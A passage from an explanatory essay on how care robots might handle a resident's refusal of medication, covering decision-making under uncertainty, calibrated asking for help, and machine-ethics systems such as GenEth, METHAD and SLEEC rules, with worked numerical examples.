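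The calculation treats a question only as a nuisance that provides some information. Many residents would rather be asked, even if their answer changed nothing, so a designer could reasonably lower the penalty the calculation assigns to asking.

### Methods for withholding a decision

The example needs a single figure for the chance of harm, which a robot may not have. *Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Berleant and Anderson, 2007), the work behind the Stanford students' slippery hill, uses information-gap theory (info-gap) to let the robot work with a range. If the range leaves the decision open, the robot works out what further information it needs and whether that information is worth gathering. In the paper's example, the best available choice has between a 40% and a 90% chance of being right, and the task requires at least 85%. Instead of acting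 on that choice immediately, the robot gathers more information until the low end of the range reaches 85%.

In the refusal case, suppose the robot knows only that the chance of harm lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The threshold of 0.3 falls inside that range, so the robot cannot yet decide and should ask. If the range were 0.05 to 0.2, it could accept the refusal without knowing the exact figure. Info-gap theory is a method for finding a choice that is good enough despite the robot's ignorance, whereas most methods are for finding the best one. Berleant and Anderson demonstrated it by calculating with deliberately unrealistic numbers and did not try it on a robot.

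The web page *guided tour* objects that info-gap theory tests a decision only near a starting estimate. This matters for medicines because, if a resident's kidneys have failed since anyone last updated her record, the true risk may lie far outside any range the robot would check.

Gert-Jan Lokhorst's proposal, which the students also cite, addresses a different doubt, about whether the robot's moral standards are in order. A set of rules can be inconsistent or incomplete, and its consequences depend on the logic the robot uses. Lokhorst therefore sketched a monitoring module that tests each logic before the robot uses it. The module rejects a logic if it allows absurd conclusions, such as that whatever happens is obligatory. Of the seven logics he tried, one passed. For that one and one other, the module could in principle go on checking forever, which he concedes would be fatal in a hospital,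 although it didn't happen in his tests. A monitor like this could stop a robot from reasoning badly about its duties, but it could not detect whether the tablets make the resident sick, so it is much less useful than info-gap theory for the refusal case.

Planning under partial observation, which uses a model called a partially observable Markov decision process, is the most developed of the older methods. The robot keeps a probability for every state the world might be in, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses actions by their expected results over the steps ahead. Asking a question is one of these actions. It carries a penalty, and the answer may change the probabilities. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, describes a version in which the robot learns about the state of the world only by accepting a penalty to have a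 human tell it the full state. The refusal example has the same structure if the answer is perfectly reliable.

Pearl used this kind of planning too. *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (2012) describes its controller as having 576 possible states, defined by features such as where the robot was and what it had to remind the person about. Choosing an action would have been trivial if the state had been certain, but Pearl's speech recognition and location sensors were unreliable. Exact solutions take too much computing, so the designers split the problem into a hierarchy of smaller ones. Pearl's developers also worked on finding the person when a reminder was due, and *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) describes a planner that searches a building while accounting for how people move around it.

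Somebody must supply such a planner with the probabilities and costs. Berleant and Anderson object that the probabilities may be unavailable or may change with conditions. This objection is serious for refusals, because few care homes could say how often a refused tablet leads to harm.

### Robots that know when to ask

A simpler approach uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Its designer can make it return "don't know" whenever the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold. This works only if the probabilities match how often the guesses are right, and those from language models are often far too high.

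Engineers now commonly correct for overconfidence with conformal prediction. They collect example situations, label the right choice in each, and record the probability the model gave it. They then set a cut-off that the right choice would have cleared in, say, 85% of the examples. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that clears the cut-off. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023 that goes ahead if one option is left and asks for help if there are several.

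KnowNo assumed that the robot could carry out whatever it chose. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped that assumption by adding a "none of the above" option. Their robot arm acts if one workable option remains, asks a question if several do, and requests physical help from a person if only "none of the above" is left. In one task it had to put a cup into a bin marked clean or one marked dirty, and half the instructions, such as "move the cup to a bin", did not specify which. Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 examples and tested it on 40 more. Asking raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15% compared with an earlier method that never checked the model's confidence.

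The robot also needed less human effort. On the cup task, people intervened in 6% of steps on average, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. These figures count each question as one step, assuming that answering is easy. The model's performance depended heavily on the prompt. When told to reason step by step before giving its probabilities, it often saw ambiguity everywhere, and the robot asked for clarification in nearly 100% of cases. It did better when it first listed what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning was.

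This is good evidence that a robot does not have to decide when it lacks information, but weaker evidence about refusals. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration examples, and it is an average across situations, so the failures could fall mostly on the frailest residents. Calibration also needs somebody to label the right choice, which is easy when the choice is about a cup, but two experienced nurses might label the same case of a refused tablet differently.

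### Who carries the burden of asking

A care home that buys a robot because it is short of nurses will not want one that keeps calling them. In the appendix to their review, Leineweber and colleagues quote a passage from Seefeldt and Hülsken-Giesler (2020) about a German home-care service that was among the first in its region to use autonomous systems. The robot requested blood-pressure readings, sent them to the service and judged them against fixed values. "We had too many false alarms. That's expensive," says a character called Adler, and a colleague points out that blood pressure differs from person to person. The passage reads like a teaching scenario, so it should not count as a documented failure, but the problem it describes is realistic. A man whose pressure is normally 145 will set off an alarm with a limit of 140 on most days, even when he is well.

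That fault comes from using a single threshold for everybody, and a graded estimate for each patient would reduce it. Asking the patient can also reduce calls. Suppose residents refuse twelve doses in an evening and the figures from the refusal example apply to each. A robot that reports every refusal calls the nurse twelve times and misses no dangerous refusals. One that asks first and gets reliable answers calls her three times on average. If the answers are right only 80% of the time, it calls her about four times and misses an average of 0.6 dangerous refusals an evening. The home ought to know how many dangerous refusals it would miss in exchange for fewer calls to the nurse.

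Asking residents questions also burdens them. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that takes this burden into account when feeding people who cannot feed themselves. The researchers had 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists simulating such limitations and 89 people without limitations answer a robot's questions, mostly while doing another task, and rate the effort. They used the ratings to build a model that predicts how burdensome the next question will be. The robot asks how to pick up a piece of food only if its uncertainty about the best method outweighs the predicted burden. In a study with 19 users, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, it succeeded 26% more often than a robot that never asked, and its questions added 47% less to the users' workload than those of a robot that always asked.

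In simulations, Banerjee and colleagues found that the robot asked less when they used ratings from people with mobility limitations and therapists, who found the questions more tiring. Its average success fell from 0.67 to 0.34, hardly better than the 0.29 of a robot that never asked. The robot may therefore ask the fewest questions of the people who most need it to get things right. The method also assumes that the person always gives the best answer. This is reasonable when the question is about a slice of banana, but a frightened resident who is refusing a tablet may not give the best answer.

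Later work tries to reduce how often robots need help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains a language-model planner so that conformal prediction leaves a single option more often, and reports substantially fewer requests for help, including in robot trials on tasks unlike those in training. This could reduce nurses' workload, provided the calibration holds for the residents the robot meets.

If the nurse is busy for the next two hours, a robot that calls her has in effect accepted the refusal, though the log will still record that it deferred to a human. The home needs to decide in advance what the robot does while it waits and how urgent a refusal must be before the robot interrupts her. The home can also include the nurse's time in the calculation. If that raises the penalty for a call from 3 to 5, the threshold for calling without asking first rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Asking a reliable question is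 still better than accepting the refusal, with an average penalty of 1.75 against 2.5, but a resident who cannot answer would have to be in considerably more danger before the robot called anyone to see her.

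## Weighing benefit, harm and the patient's wishes

The calculation of when a robot should ask a question uses penalties that someone has already set for a harmful missed dose and for an unwanted call to the nurse. Setting those penalties is the hard part, and it is usually what people have in mind when they say that a care robot cannot weigh advantages against disadvantages. They doubt that a machine can tell, as a nurse can, that a morning of nausea is worth putting up with to avoid a stroke but not to take a vitamin.

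### Weighing, ranking and specifying

Weighing two considerations means deciding by how much is at stake on each side. When a resident refuses a tablet, the refusal is a reason not to call a nurse, and the good the tablet would do is a reason to call one. The refusal outweighs the benefit if the tablet is a vitamin, but might not if it is a heart drug, because the drug would do more good.

A care home could instead rank its duties, for example by putting respect for the resident's decision above everything else. A lower duty could then never outweigh a higher one. A ranking is easy to program and explain, but it doesn't account for how much each duty is at stake in a given case.

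Another way to resolve a conflict is to make one of the duties more specific. "Respect autonomy" might become "accept the refusal of a resident who knows what the drug is for and what may happen without it". If a resident thinks her heart tablet is a sleeping pill, the narrower duty doesn't apply to her refusal, so it no longer conflicts with calling a nurse. But someone has to decide how narrow to make the duty, often by weighing the cases it would cover and those it would exclude.

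Computers have been able to weigh benefits against harms in a simple way for two decades. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy, which follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each action and each person affected, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from 2 to −2, and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose a nurse's visit is very likely to be somewhat unpleasant for the resident (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), and missing the tablet is somewhat likely to be very unpleasant (−2 × 0.5 = −1). Jeremy would recommend calling the nurse, because −0.8 is the higher total.

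Anderson and colleagues moved on from Jeremy because a theory that only adds up pleasure can permit killing one person to save five. They wanted a program that could weigh different kinds of duties, which is much harder than adding up pleasure.

### Ross's duties and the missing scale

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, none of which always overrides the others. His list, as Anderson and colleagues give it, has seven: keep your promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve yourself. These are prima facie duties, which still matter when a more important duty overrides them. For example, a nurse who rightly calls the doctor against a resident's wishes may still owe the resident an explanation.

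Ross thought that avoiding harm was generally a stronger duty than doing good, but he offered no method beyond intuition for resolving actual conflicts between duties. Anderson and colleagues object that relying on intuition lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing.

A method may be hard to find because the duties lack a common scale. Suppose a resident takes a blood thinner that lowers her risk of a stroke but requires regular blood tests, which frighten her. After careful thought, neither continuing nor stopping seems better. If the two options were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as one fewer test each year, should make it the better choice, but often it doesn't. Some philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable, others that they are only roughly equal, and others that one is better but we can't tell which.

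A program that gives each option a single number cannot represent incomparable options, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, since nurses also have to act in such cases. If neither option is better, a robot that acts on either has not chosen the worse one. The resident's preference is then a good reason to choose one of them, and perhaps the only reason left.

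Jonathan Dancy, the particularist, raises a different difficulty by arguing that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. A drug's ability to prolong a resident's life is normally a reason to give it, but may be a reason to withhold it if she is dying and wants her life to end. A follower of Ross can reply that the duty is only to do her good, and that a longer life would not be good for her. If so, somebody has to decide whether a longer life would benefit this resident before any weighing can start.

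### Whether a refusal is a weight or a bar

If a resident has decision-making capacity, her refusal may rule out an option however much good it would do. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, describe informed refusal by a fully capable patient as a right enshrined in law. They add that most ethicists would not let doctors infringe a patient's substantial autonomy interests even to prevent certain death.

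Anderson and colleagues give the example of a man who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although the infection will probably kill him without it. They hold that the health worker must accept his decision because it is his body and the decision is fully autonomous. By this they mean that he understands his condition and the consequences, that neither other people nor a lack of money forces him to refuse, and that his decision does not come from pain, medication or an irrational fear that will probably pass.

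In the refusal case, the bar on treatment without consent forbids the robot to force the tablet on the resident or hide it in her food. It does not by itself forbid asking why she refused or telling the nurse who is responsible for her medicines. Those actions still have drawbacks, since a fourth reminder can amount to bullying and some residents would hate the nurse to hear of a refusal. A sensible design therefore bars treatment without consent and has the robot weigh the benefits and harms of its other options.

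The definition of capacity that Meier and colleagues quote requires patients to be able to understand, weigh and communicate a decision, and to appreciate the medical consequences of their situation. Patients have these abilities to different degrees, but clinicians usually have to give a yes-or-no answer, so they need a threshold. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, on whose intuitions Anderson and colleagues drew for some of their verdicts, favoured a threshold that rises with the danger of the patient's choice. A resident might then be capable enough to accept a heart drug but not to refuse it, which critics find absurd. Such a threshold also brings back the weighing of harm against the patient's wishes, because the harm that could not outweigh a capable refusal now helps determine whether the refusal was capable.

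If a patient lacks capacity, any valid instructions she wrote earlier usually come first, then the judgement of someone who knows her wishes, and finally her best interests. Her present refusal is no longer binding, but it should still have some weight. Meier and colleagues cite a growing number of authors who argue that the preferences of patients without capacity should count where possible.

Doubt about a resident's capacity is mainly a reason for the robot to call a nurse, since another reminder won't resolve it. Designers also have to make sure the robot never treats the refusal itself as a sign of confusion, because capable residents would then lose their right to refuse whenever they used it.

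### Learning a principle from agreed cases

Ross gave no procedure for settling conflicts, and the Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, tried to supply one. They proposed collecting cases on which ethicists agree and having a program infer a principle that fits them all.

The first program to weigh benefit, harm and the patient's wishes was MedEthEx, which advises health workers when a capable adult patient has refused a treatment. The worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action scores from −2 (a serious violation of the duty) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction of it) for beneficence and for non-maleficence. For autonomy, trying again scores −1, accepting a refusal that seems less than fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2. Anderson and colleagues counted 18 possible cases and report that MedEthEx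 needed only four cases and their verdicts to learn a principle that covered the other 14.

MedEthEx started with its duties and scales already defined. A later program, GenEth, works out its own in dialogue with an ethicist, and Anderson and Anderson describe in *GENETH* how it did this for a medication reminder. In one case, a patient has refused a dose, and the robot can notify an overseer (here, the nurse) or notify no one.

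In the ethicist's first case, going without a drug would harm the patient, and the ethicist judged that notifying was right. From this GenEth inferred a duty to minimise harm. Notifying satisfies that duty, so it scores +1, and not notifying scores −1. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a duty differential of 1 − (−1) = 2. A differential is positive when notifying does better on that duty and negative when it does worse.

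In the next case, the tablet would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action was not to notify. Because that action had less benefit, GenEth proposed a duty to minimise benefit, which the ethicist had to reject. Once this was replaced with a duty to maximise benefit, nothing favoured the right action, so GenEth prompted the ethicist for a missing feature. The ethicist added respect for autonomy, scored +1 for not notifying and −1 for notifying, then added the same scores to the opening case.

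In the last of the original cases, a drug would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist wanted the robot to notify. But this case had the same scores as the comfort tablet, which had the opposite verdict. The ethicist resolved the contradiction by widening the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2.

| What the dose would do | Harm, benefit and autonomy differentials | Ethicist's verdict |
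|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | (2, 0, −2) | Notify |
| Make the patient slightly more comfortable | (0, 2, −2) | Do not notify |
| End debilitating symptoms | (0, 4, −2) | Notify |

GenEth turns such verdicts into a principle made of lower bounds, which are the smallest differentials an action may have and still count as preferable. It begins with every bound at its minimum, so any action counts as preferable to any other. It also reverses each verdict to produce an example of a wrong answer. Then it raises the bounds step by step until they exclude all the wrong answers. If this would also exclude a right answer, it adds another clause to accept that answer.

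From the three cases, GenEth learned that notifying is preferable if any of these conditions holds:

- the harm differential is at least 1;
- the benefit differential is at least 3;
- the harm differential is at least −1, the benefit differential at least −3 and the autonomy differential at least −1.

Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives the same bounds for a robot that uses this principle. To choose between two actions, the robot checks whether each satisfies the principle when compared with the other. If only one does, the robot performs it. If both do, the robot treats them as equal and may perform either.

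### Three refusals worked through

For the comfort tablet, the differentials for harm, benefit and autonomy are (0, 2, −2). The harm differential is below the required 1, and the benefit differential is below the required 3. The combined condition also fails, because the autonomy differential is below the minimum of −1. Notifying is therefore not preferable. Reversing the comparison changes the differentials to (0, −2, 2), which satisfies the combined condition, so the robot accepts the refusal.

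For the drug that ends debilitating symptoms, the differentials are (0, 4, −2). The benefit differential is above 3, so notifying is preferable. The reverse, (0, −4, 2), meets none of the conditions, so the robot notifies the nurse. The resident's wish counted as much against notifying as it did with the comfort tablet, but the benefit of notifying was greater. The robot therefore weighs benefit against the resident's wish, at least in the sense that the size of the benefit decided the outcome.

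GenEth had learned from both of those cases, so it was bound to get them right. A new case is a better test. Suppose that a resident's tablets have begun to make her ill, that a nurse would probably press her to take one, and that the scores for notifying the nurse are (−1, −3, −1). Notifying is now worse for her on every duty, yet it counts as preferable because all three numbers exactly meet the bounds of the combined condition. The reverse, (1, 3, 1), also counts as preferable, on harm alone. The robot therefore treats the two actions as equal and might call the nurse.

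The mistake comes from the way GenEth sets its bounds. The lowest possible differentials are −2 for harm, −4 for benefit and −2 for autonomy, and each bound in the combined condition is just one step higher. One step was enough to exclude the three wrong answers, and no example required more. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge this risk and call verdicts on untested cases provisional. GenEth checks that the action an ethicist prefers is better on at least one duty, but it does this only for the cases the ethicist enters, not for the principle's answers to new cases.

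Ties of this kind are common. The scoring ranges allow 225 combinations of differentials, and the principle treats the two actions as equal in 111 of them. Many of those combinations may never occur in practice, so the robot would not necessarily face a tie in half its decisions. The principle never ranks an action that is worse on every duty above the alternative, because the reverse comparison always passes. A programmer could remove the absurd ties by having the robot reject any action that is worse on every duty. But this check would not catch a principle that gives too much weight to benefit, since each answer would still have something in its favour.

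A simple weighted sum avoids the problem. If harm has a weight of 2, benefit 0.75 and autonomy 1, and a positive total means the robot should notify the nurse, the three training cases come to 2, −0.5 and 1, which match the ethicist's verdicts. The case that is worse on every duty comes to −5.25, so the robot would not notify the nurse. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, reject such sums because their earlier work proved that fixed weights could not capture how duties interact. They also want a robot that can explain a decision by pointing to a condition and the case behind it. Those are good reasons in general, but in this example their more elaborate method is no more accurate than the sum.

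The ties also cause problems when there are more than two options. Anderson and Anderson describe the preference relation as transitive, which would let a robot sort any list of actions from best to worst. But under the medication principle, an action scoring (1, 2, 1) ties with one scoring (0, 0, 0), which ties with one scoring (−1, −2, −1), yet the first beats the third. A robot's choice could therefore depend on the order in which it compared the actions. This cannot happen in the two-action dilemma that the principle comes from, but the refusal case has four actions.

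These ties come from having only three examples, so they aren't evidence about the values themselves. They resemble ties between incomparable values only because a small improvement doesn't break them.

The method also fits Ross's view rather than Dancy's. Under a lower bound, doing better on a duty can only count in an action's favour, so a feature that counts for an action in one case can never count against an action in another. When two cases seem to show otherwise, GenEth requires a new feature, a wider scale or a changed verdict. Anderson and Anderson tried this with a patient who did not respond to the reminder. The tablet offered only a small benefit, so the scores matched those of the comfort tablet, but the ethicist wanted the robot to notify because silence is worrying in a way that a refusal isn't. The program added a duty to maximise interaction. Such a fix may always be possible,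 but someone must first notice that the case is different.

### The principle in a robot

The Andersons put a prototype of this system into Nao, a small humanoid robot. They believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. They also wrote a scenario about EthEl, an imagined eldercare robot in an assisted living facility. EthEl reminds a resident to take a tablet that will make him more comfortable. He is in a conversation and says he will take it later, so she accepts. Time passes, and a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the tablet. EthEl reminds him again, and when he ignores her, she explains the problem. He still doesn't respond, so she tells a nurse.

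EthEl can behave differently even if the resident's attitude stays the same, because the scores change as the dose becomes more urgent. This is a good answer to the complaint that a robot can only repeat its demand, but a scenario written by the designers is not evidence that a robot would do the same.

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz) describes a later, more detailed version with six actions: charge, remind, engage with the patient, warn, notify and seek a task. The robot scores each action on seven duties, including honouring commitments and maintaining its own readiness. In the paper's sample table, warning the patient scores −1 for autonomy, notifying an overseer −2 and reminding 0. Reminding is the best action because it is the only one that honours a commitment. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports that the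 method was running in both a simulated and a physical eldercare robot.

The robot computes its scores from ten perceptions, including "low battery", "medication reminder time", "ignored warning" and "refused medication". None records why the patient refused, so nausea can affect the decision only if the robot receives that information in some other way.

The medication reminder principle has a similar gap. It has a single score for respecting the patient's wishes, whereas MedEthEx distinguished a fully autonomous refusal from a doubtful one. A lucid resident who refuses her heart drug after weeks of thought gets the same autonomy score as one who refuses it while believing the year is 1962. If harm is at stake, the robot notifies the nurse in both cases. This is defensible as long as notifying the nurse only starts a conversation, but the same principle would be dangerous in a robot that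 could give the drug itself.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson compared the answers derived from GenEth's principles with those of five ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its answers. The ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the program's. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 of the questions, and on every question a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

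This agreement is less impressive than it looks. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. Roughly 60% of the questions came from the cases GenEth had learned from, where a match shows only that other ethicists share the trainer's opinion. Each dilemma also had only two possible actions, so guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

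The ethicists disagreed most about treatment refusals, where a health worker must decide whether to try again to change a patient's mind. Anderson and Anderson say that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that the ethicists agreed particularly clearly about medication reminders. They hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. But a medication reminder becomes a treatment refusal as soon as the resident says she has decided to stop taking the drug, so a care robot that gives reminders cannot always avoid treatment refusals.

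They also suggest that agreement would rise if the questions pointed out the ethical features more clearly. That is probably true, and it shows how little of the task the test covered. The ethicists read a short description in which somebody had already picked out what mattered, but a robot in a bedroom would have to do that itself.

### METHAD and clinical trade-offs

METHAD is a more ambitious attempt to weigh ethical principles, though it advises clinicians and does not control a robot. Meier and colleagues built it to assess whether a medical intervention should go ahead, using beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. They left out justice because definitions of fair distribution vary between health systems.

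The user enters 20 facts and estimates about a case, including how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely that is, and what would happen without treatment. The patient can use a slider to show whether a longer life or a better one matters more to them. Capacity has four levels, from "not capable" to "fully capable". If it is impaired, METHAD also factors in how well an advance directive fits the situation and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

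These inputs feed a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes and 54 connections. Each node represents a named concept, such as capacity or beneficence, and each connection has a positive or negative weight. A node multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. It passes this value on, and the network repeats the process until the values settle. The last node's value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

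A much smaller map with invented numbers shows how this method handles a refusal. Suppose the final node receives a benefit of 0.9 with a weight of 2, and a fully capable patient's refusal of 1 with a weight of −1. The total is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, which a standard S-curve turns into 0.69, so the advice is to treat a capable patient against her will. If the weight on refusal is −4, the total is −2.2 and the output is 0.10, which is firmly against treatment. If the weight stays at −4 but the patient's capacity is so doubtful that her refusal counts as only 0.3, the total is 0.6 and the output is 0.65, which favours treatment again.

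Since no value can exceed 1, benefit can add at most 2 to the total in this small map. A weight of −4 on a refusal by a fully capable patient therefore always outweighs the benefit. This means a system that only weighs factors can still respect every such refusal, as long as the weight is large enough. Programmers can set the weight by hand or let the system learn it.

METHAD learned its weights from training cases, and at first it gave too little weight to patient autonomy. When a capable patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, its output was between 0.3 and 0.6 too high, in favour of treating. Most of its training cases paired large benefits and small risks with a decision to treat, and the patients in those cases usually wanted the treatment. Meier and colleagues corrected the error by adding variations in which autonomy was the deciding factor. They could do this because they already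 knew the right answer, but errors would be much harder to spot on questions where nobody is sure of the answer.

The data came from 69 cases in ethics textbooks and casebooks. Where a book gave no solution, the team's ethicists entered the decision they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. A genetic algorithm started with random sets of weights, kept those whose results came closest to the answers, combined them and made occasional random changes. The team trained on two-thirds of the cases and tested on the remaining third, rotating the thirds and averaging over ten runs for each split.

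If outputs of 0.5 or more count as approval, METHAD matched the ethicists' judgements in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. Among the test cases, agreement was 92% for patients refusing treatment (after the correction), 60% for requests for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, which had only three cases. With so few examples, these breakdowns are rough indications at best.

Coin and Dubljević (2022) responded in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* by comparing METHAD with their rival ADC model, which considers the agent and the deed as well as the consequences. Meier and colleagues concede that other approaches to ethics suit some problems better than the four principles, that 20 inputs may leave out something important, and that the process is more opaque than a good discussion among ethicists. They did not intend METHAD to be used without supervision.

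Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, is no more optimistic four years later. He considers 75% far too low for clinical use and thinks real ethical decisions are best left to humans for now. He also reports that an early version of ChatGPT, tested on the case of a woman in labour who refused a caesarean, failed to treat a capable patient's refusal as decisive when only her own health was at stake. The chatbot and METHAD both mishandled refusals by capable patients, which is striking because they have very little in common technically. If a system's design explicitly ruled out treatment after such a refusal, the system would not have to learn this rule.

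### Who sets the scores and notices what matters

A machine can let a larger benefit change its decision, and it can balance a patient's wishes against her health. GenEth's principle does this with three conditions, and METHAD does it with 20 inputs. Both do it imperfectly, but their errors in weighting don't show that robots cannot weigh at all.

Both systems start from numbers that somebody else supplies. In the medication principle, raising the benefit of a tablet from 1 to 2 changes the decision from "accept the refusal" to "notify the nurse". Suppose the tablet eases the pain in a resident's hands. A doctor might call that a small benefit, while the resident, who used to play the piano, might call it considerable. The robot would calculate correctly with either score. Meier and colleagues note that outsiders often underestimate the quality of life of people with disabilities, so even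 careful professionals can enter the wrong number. Misselhorn's main objection to the Andersons' method is that it ignores such individual values.

A nurse also relies on other people's estimates. She rarely knows the chance that a missed dose will cause a stroke, and she takes the doctor's word for how much a drug matters. But she can correct an estimate when the resident tells her something new, whereas GenEth and METHAD need someone to enter the change.

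Noticing what matters is harder still. It took an ethicist to see that silence differs from refusal, and without that case the robot would have accepted a patient's silence as a choice. The next missing feature might be that a patient refuses her tablets only when her son is in the room, or that the tablets are a new colour and she thinks they are someone else's. A robot that could not detect either would weigh the remaining features and accept or report the refusal, with no sign that anything was missing.

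## Rules with exceptions, and values set by the patient

GenEth and METHAD learned from people's verdicts, and both sometimes gave answers nobody had intended. A care home could instead ask people to write the robot's rules and exceptions, and check them before the robot works with residents. This might give the robot the "reliable set of ethics" that Gelinas asked for, depending on what counts as reliable.

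### Five tests of reliability

An ethical framework for a care robot has to be consistent, which means that it never requires two incompatible actions and gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. It has to cover the situations the robot will meet, even if it only tells the robot to fetch a nurse in unusual ones. Someone must be able to check it for mistakes before the robot works with residents. It should fail safely, so that a camera error leads to an unnecessary question rather than an injury. It also has to be acceptable to the residents, relatives and nurses it affects.

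Some of these tests are easy to pass. The rule "never remind anybody of anything" is consistent, covers every case and takes a minute to check, but no care home would want it. Doing better on one test can also mean doing worse on another. Every exception that improves coverage might contradict another rule, and a robot that adapts to each resident is harder to check before delivery.

### Turning a principle into a rule

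*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for writing SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Each rule is defeasible, meaning it holds unless a stated exception applies.

One example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. A group of users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers starts from broad principles, such as Ross's duties, autonomy and privacy. These are too vague for a robot to follow, so the group picks something concrete to stand for each one. For instance, consent can stand for autonomy, and the robot can use speech recognition to detect whether the user consents. The group matches these stand-ins to what the robot can sense and do, and so produces simple rules. It then looks for ways each rule could hurt somebody or violate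 another principle, and writes exceptions. An exception can cause new problems, so the group keeps reviewing the rule until further changes add nothing useful.

Under one simple rule, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects her autonomy, but if she is undressed, the neighbours may see her. The group adds an exception so that if she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. In the next round, somebody points out that a refusal might upset her badly. Townsend and colleagues count this as a severe harm, so they add an exception to the exception, and the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed.

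Under the finished rule, the robot opens the curtains when asked if the user is dressed, refuses and explains why if the user is undressed but calm, and opens them if the user is undressed and very upset. The group could add more exceptions, such as one for a user who asks at night with the lights off. Under another of their rules, the robot closes the curtains before dressing someone, unless the home is on the third floor or above.

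The rule is precise enough to criticise, which is an advantage over a principle. The privacy it protects belongs to the woman who gave the order, and she may not care what the neighbours see. A carer would probably ask, "You've nothing on, shall I open them anyway?" The rule doesn't have the robot ask this, so she must become highly distressed to get her way. It also requires the robot to recognise distress, which is much harder than recognising a command.

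### What "unless" means to a machine

A computer needs an exact meaning for "unless", and an early choice caused problems. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, a paper from January 2026, traces them to reading "unless" as "or", an interpretation it credits to the philosopher W. V. Quine. The curtain rule then becomes "the robot opens the curtains, or the user is undressed, or she is highly distressed". Applying each exception separately would instead give "the robot opens them or she is undressed, and the robot opens them or she is highly distressed".

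The two versions give different results for a user who is undressed but calm. The first lets the robot leave the curtains closed because she is undressed, while the second requires it to open them because she isn't distressed. Neither requires the robot to open the curtains for a user who is both undressed and distressed, although the last exception was meant to require this. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) therefore restates the rule as a chain in which each exception replaces the instruction before it. Nicolas Troquard and colleagues had already given SLEEC rules a precise logic in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), and shown that standard problem-solving software could reason with it.

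### How software finds conflicts and gaps

With an exact meaning, a program can search the rules for trouble before anyone builds the robot. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, show this with ALMI, a prototype home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook pasta and calls for help after a fall or a fire. Two of its rules were:

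- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

These rules can conflict, even though both look sensible. Suppose she falls, tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must then call within two minutes, but must not call for another three. The software found this conflict by looking for a sequence of events in which no action obeys both rules.

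Another check looks for rules so strict that they stop the robot from doing its job. Under the second rule, the robot would never call for help for a woman lying unconscious on the floor, because she cannot assent. Yet getting help in such cases is the main reason to have the robot. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception to cover only a user who is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. An ethicist training GenEth had to notice without help that silence differs from refusal. Here, a program drew attention to the difference, but only because somebody had specified that the robot must be able to help an unresponsive person.

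Software can detect a conflict between rules without finding a good way to resolve it. Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the smoke alarm conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute. That works for fires, but when there is no fire, the robot would have to respect a fully conscious woman's "no" for only a minute. Making the alarm an exception to the ban would have avoided this. The researchers do give the alarm priority when they describe how the working robot would apply its rules.

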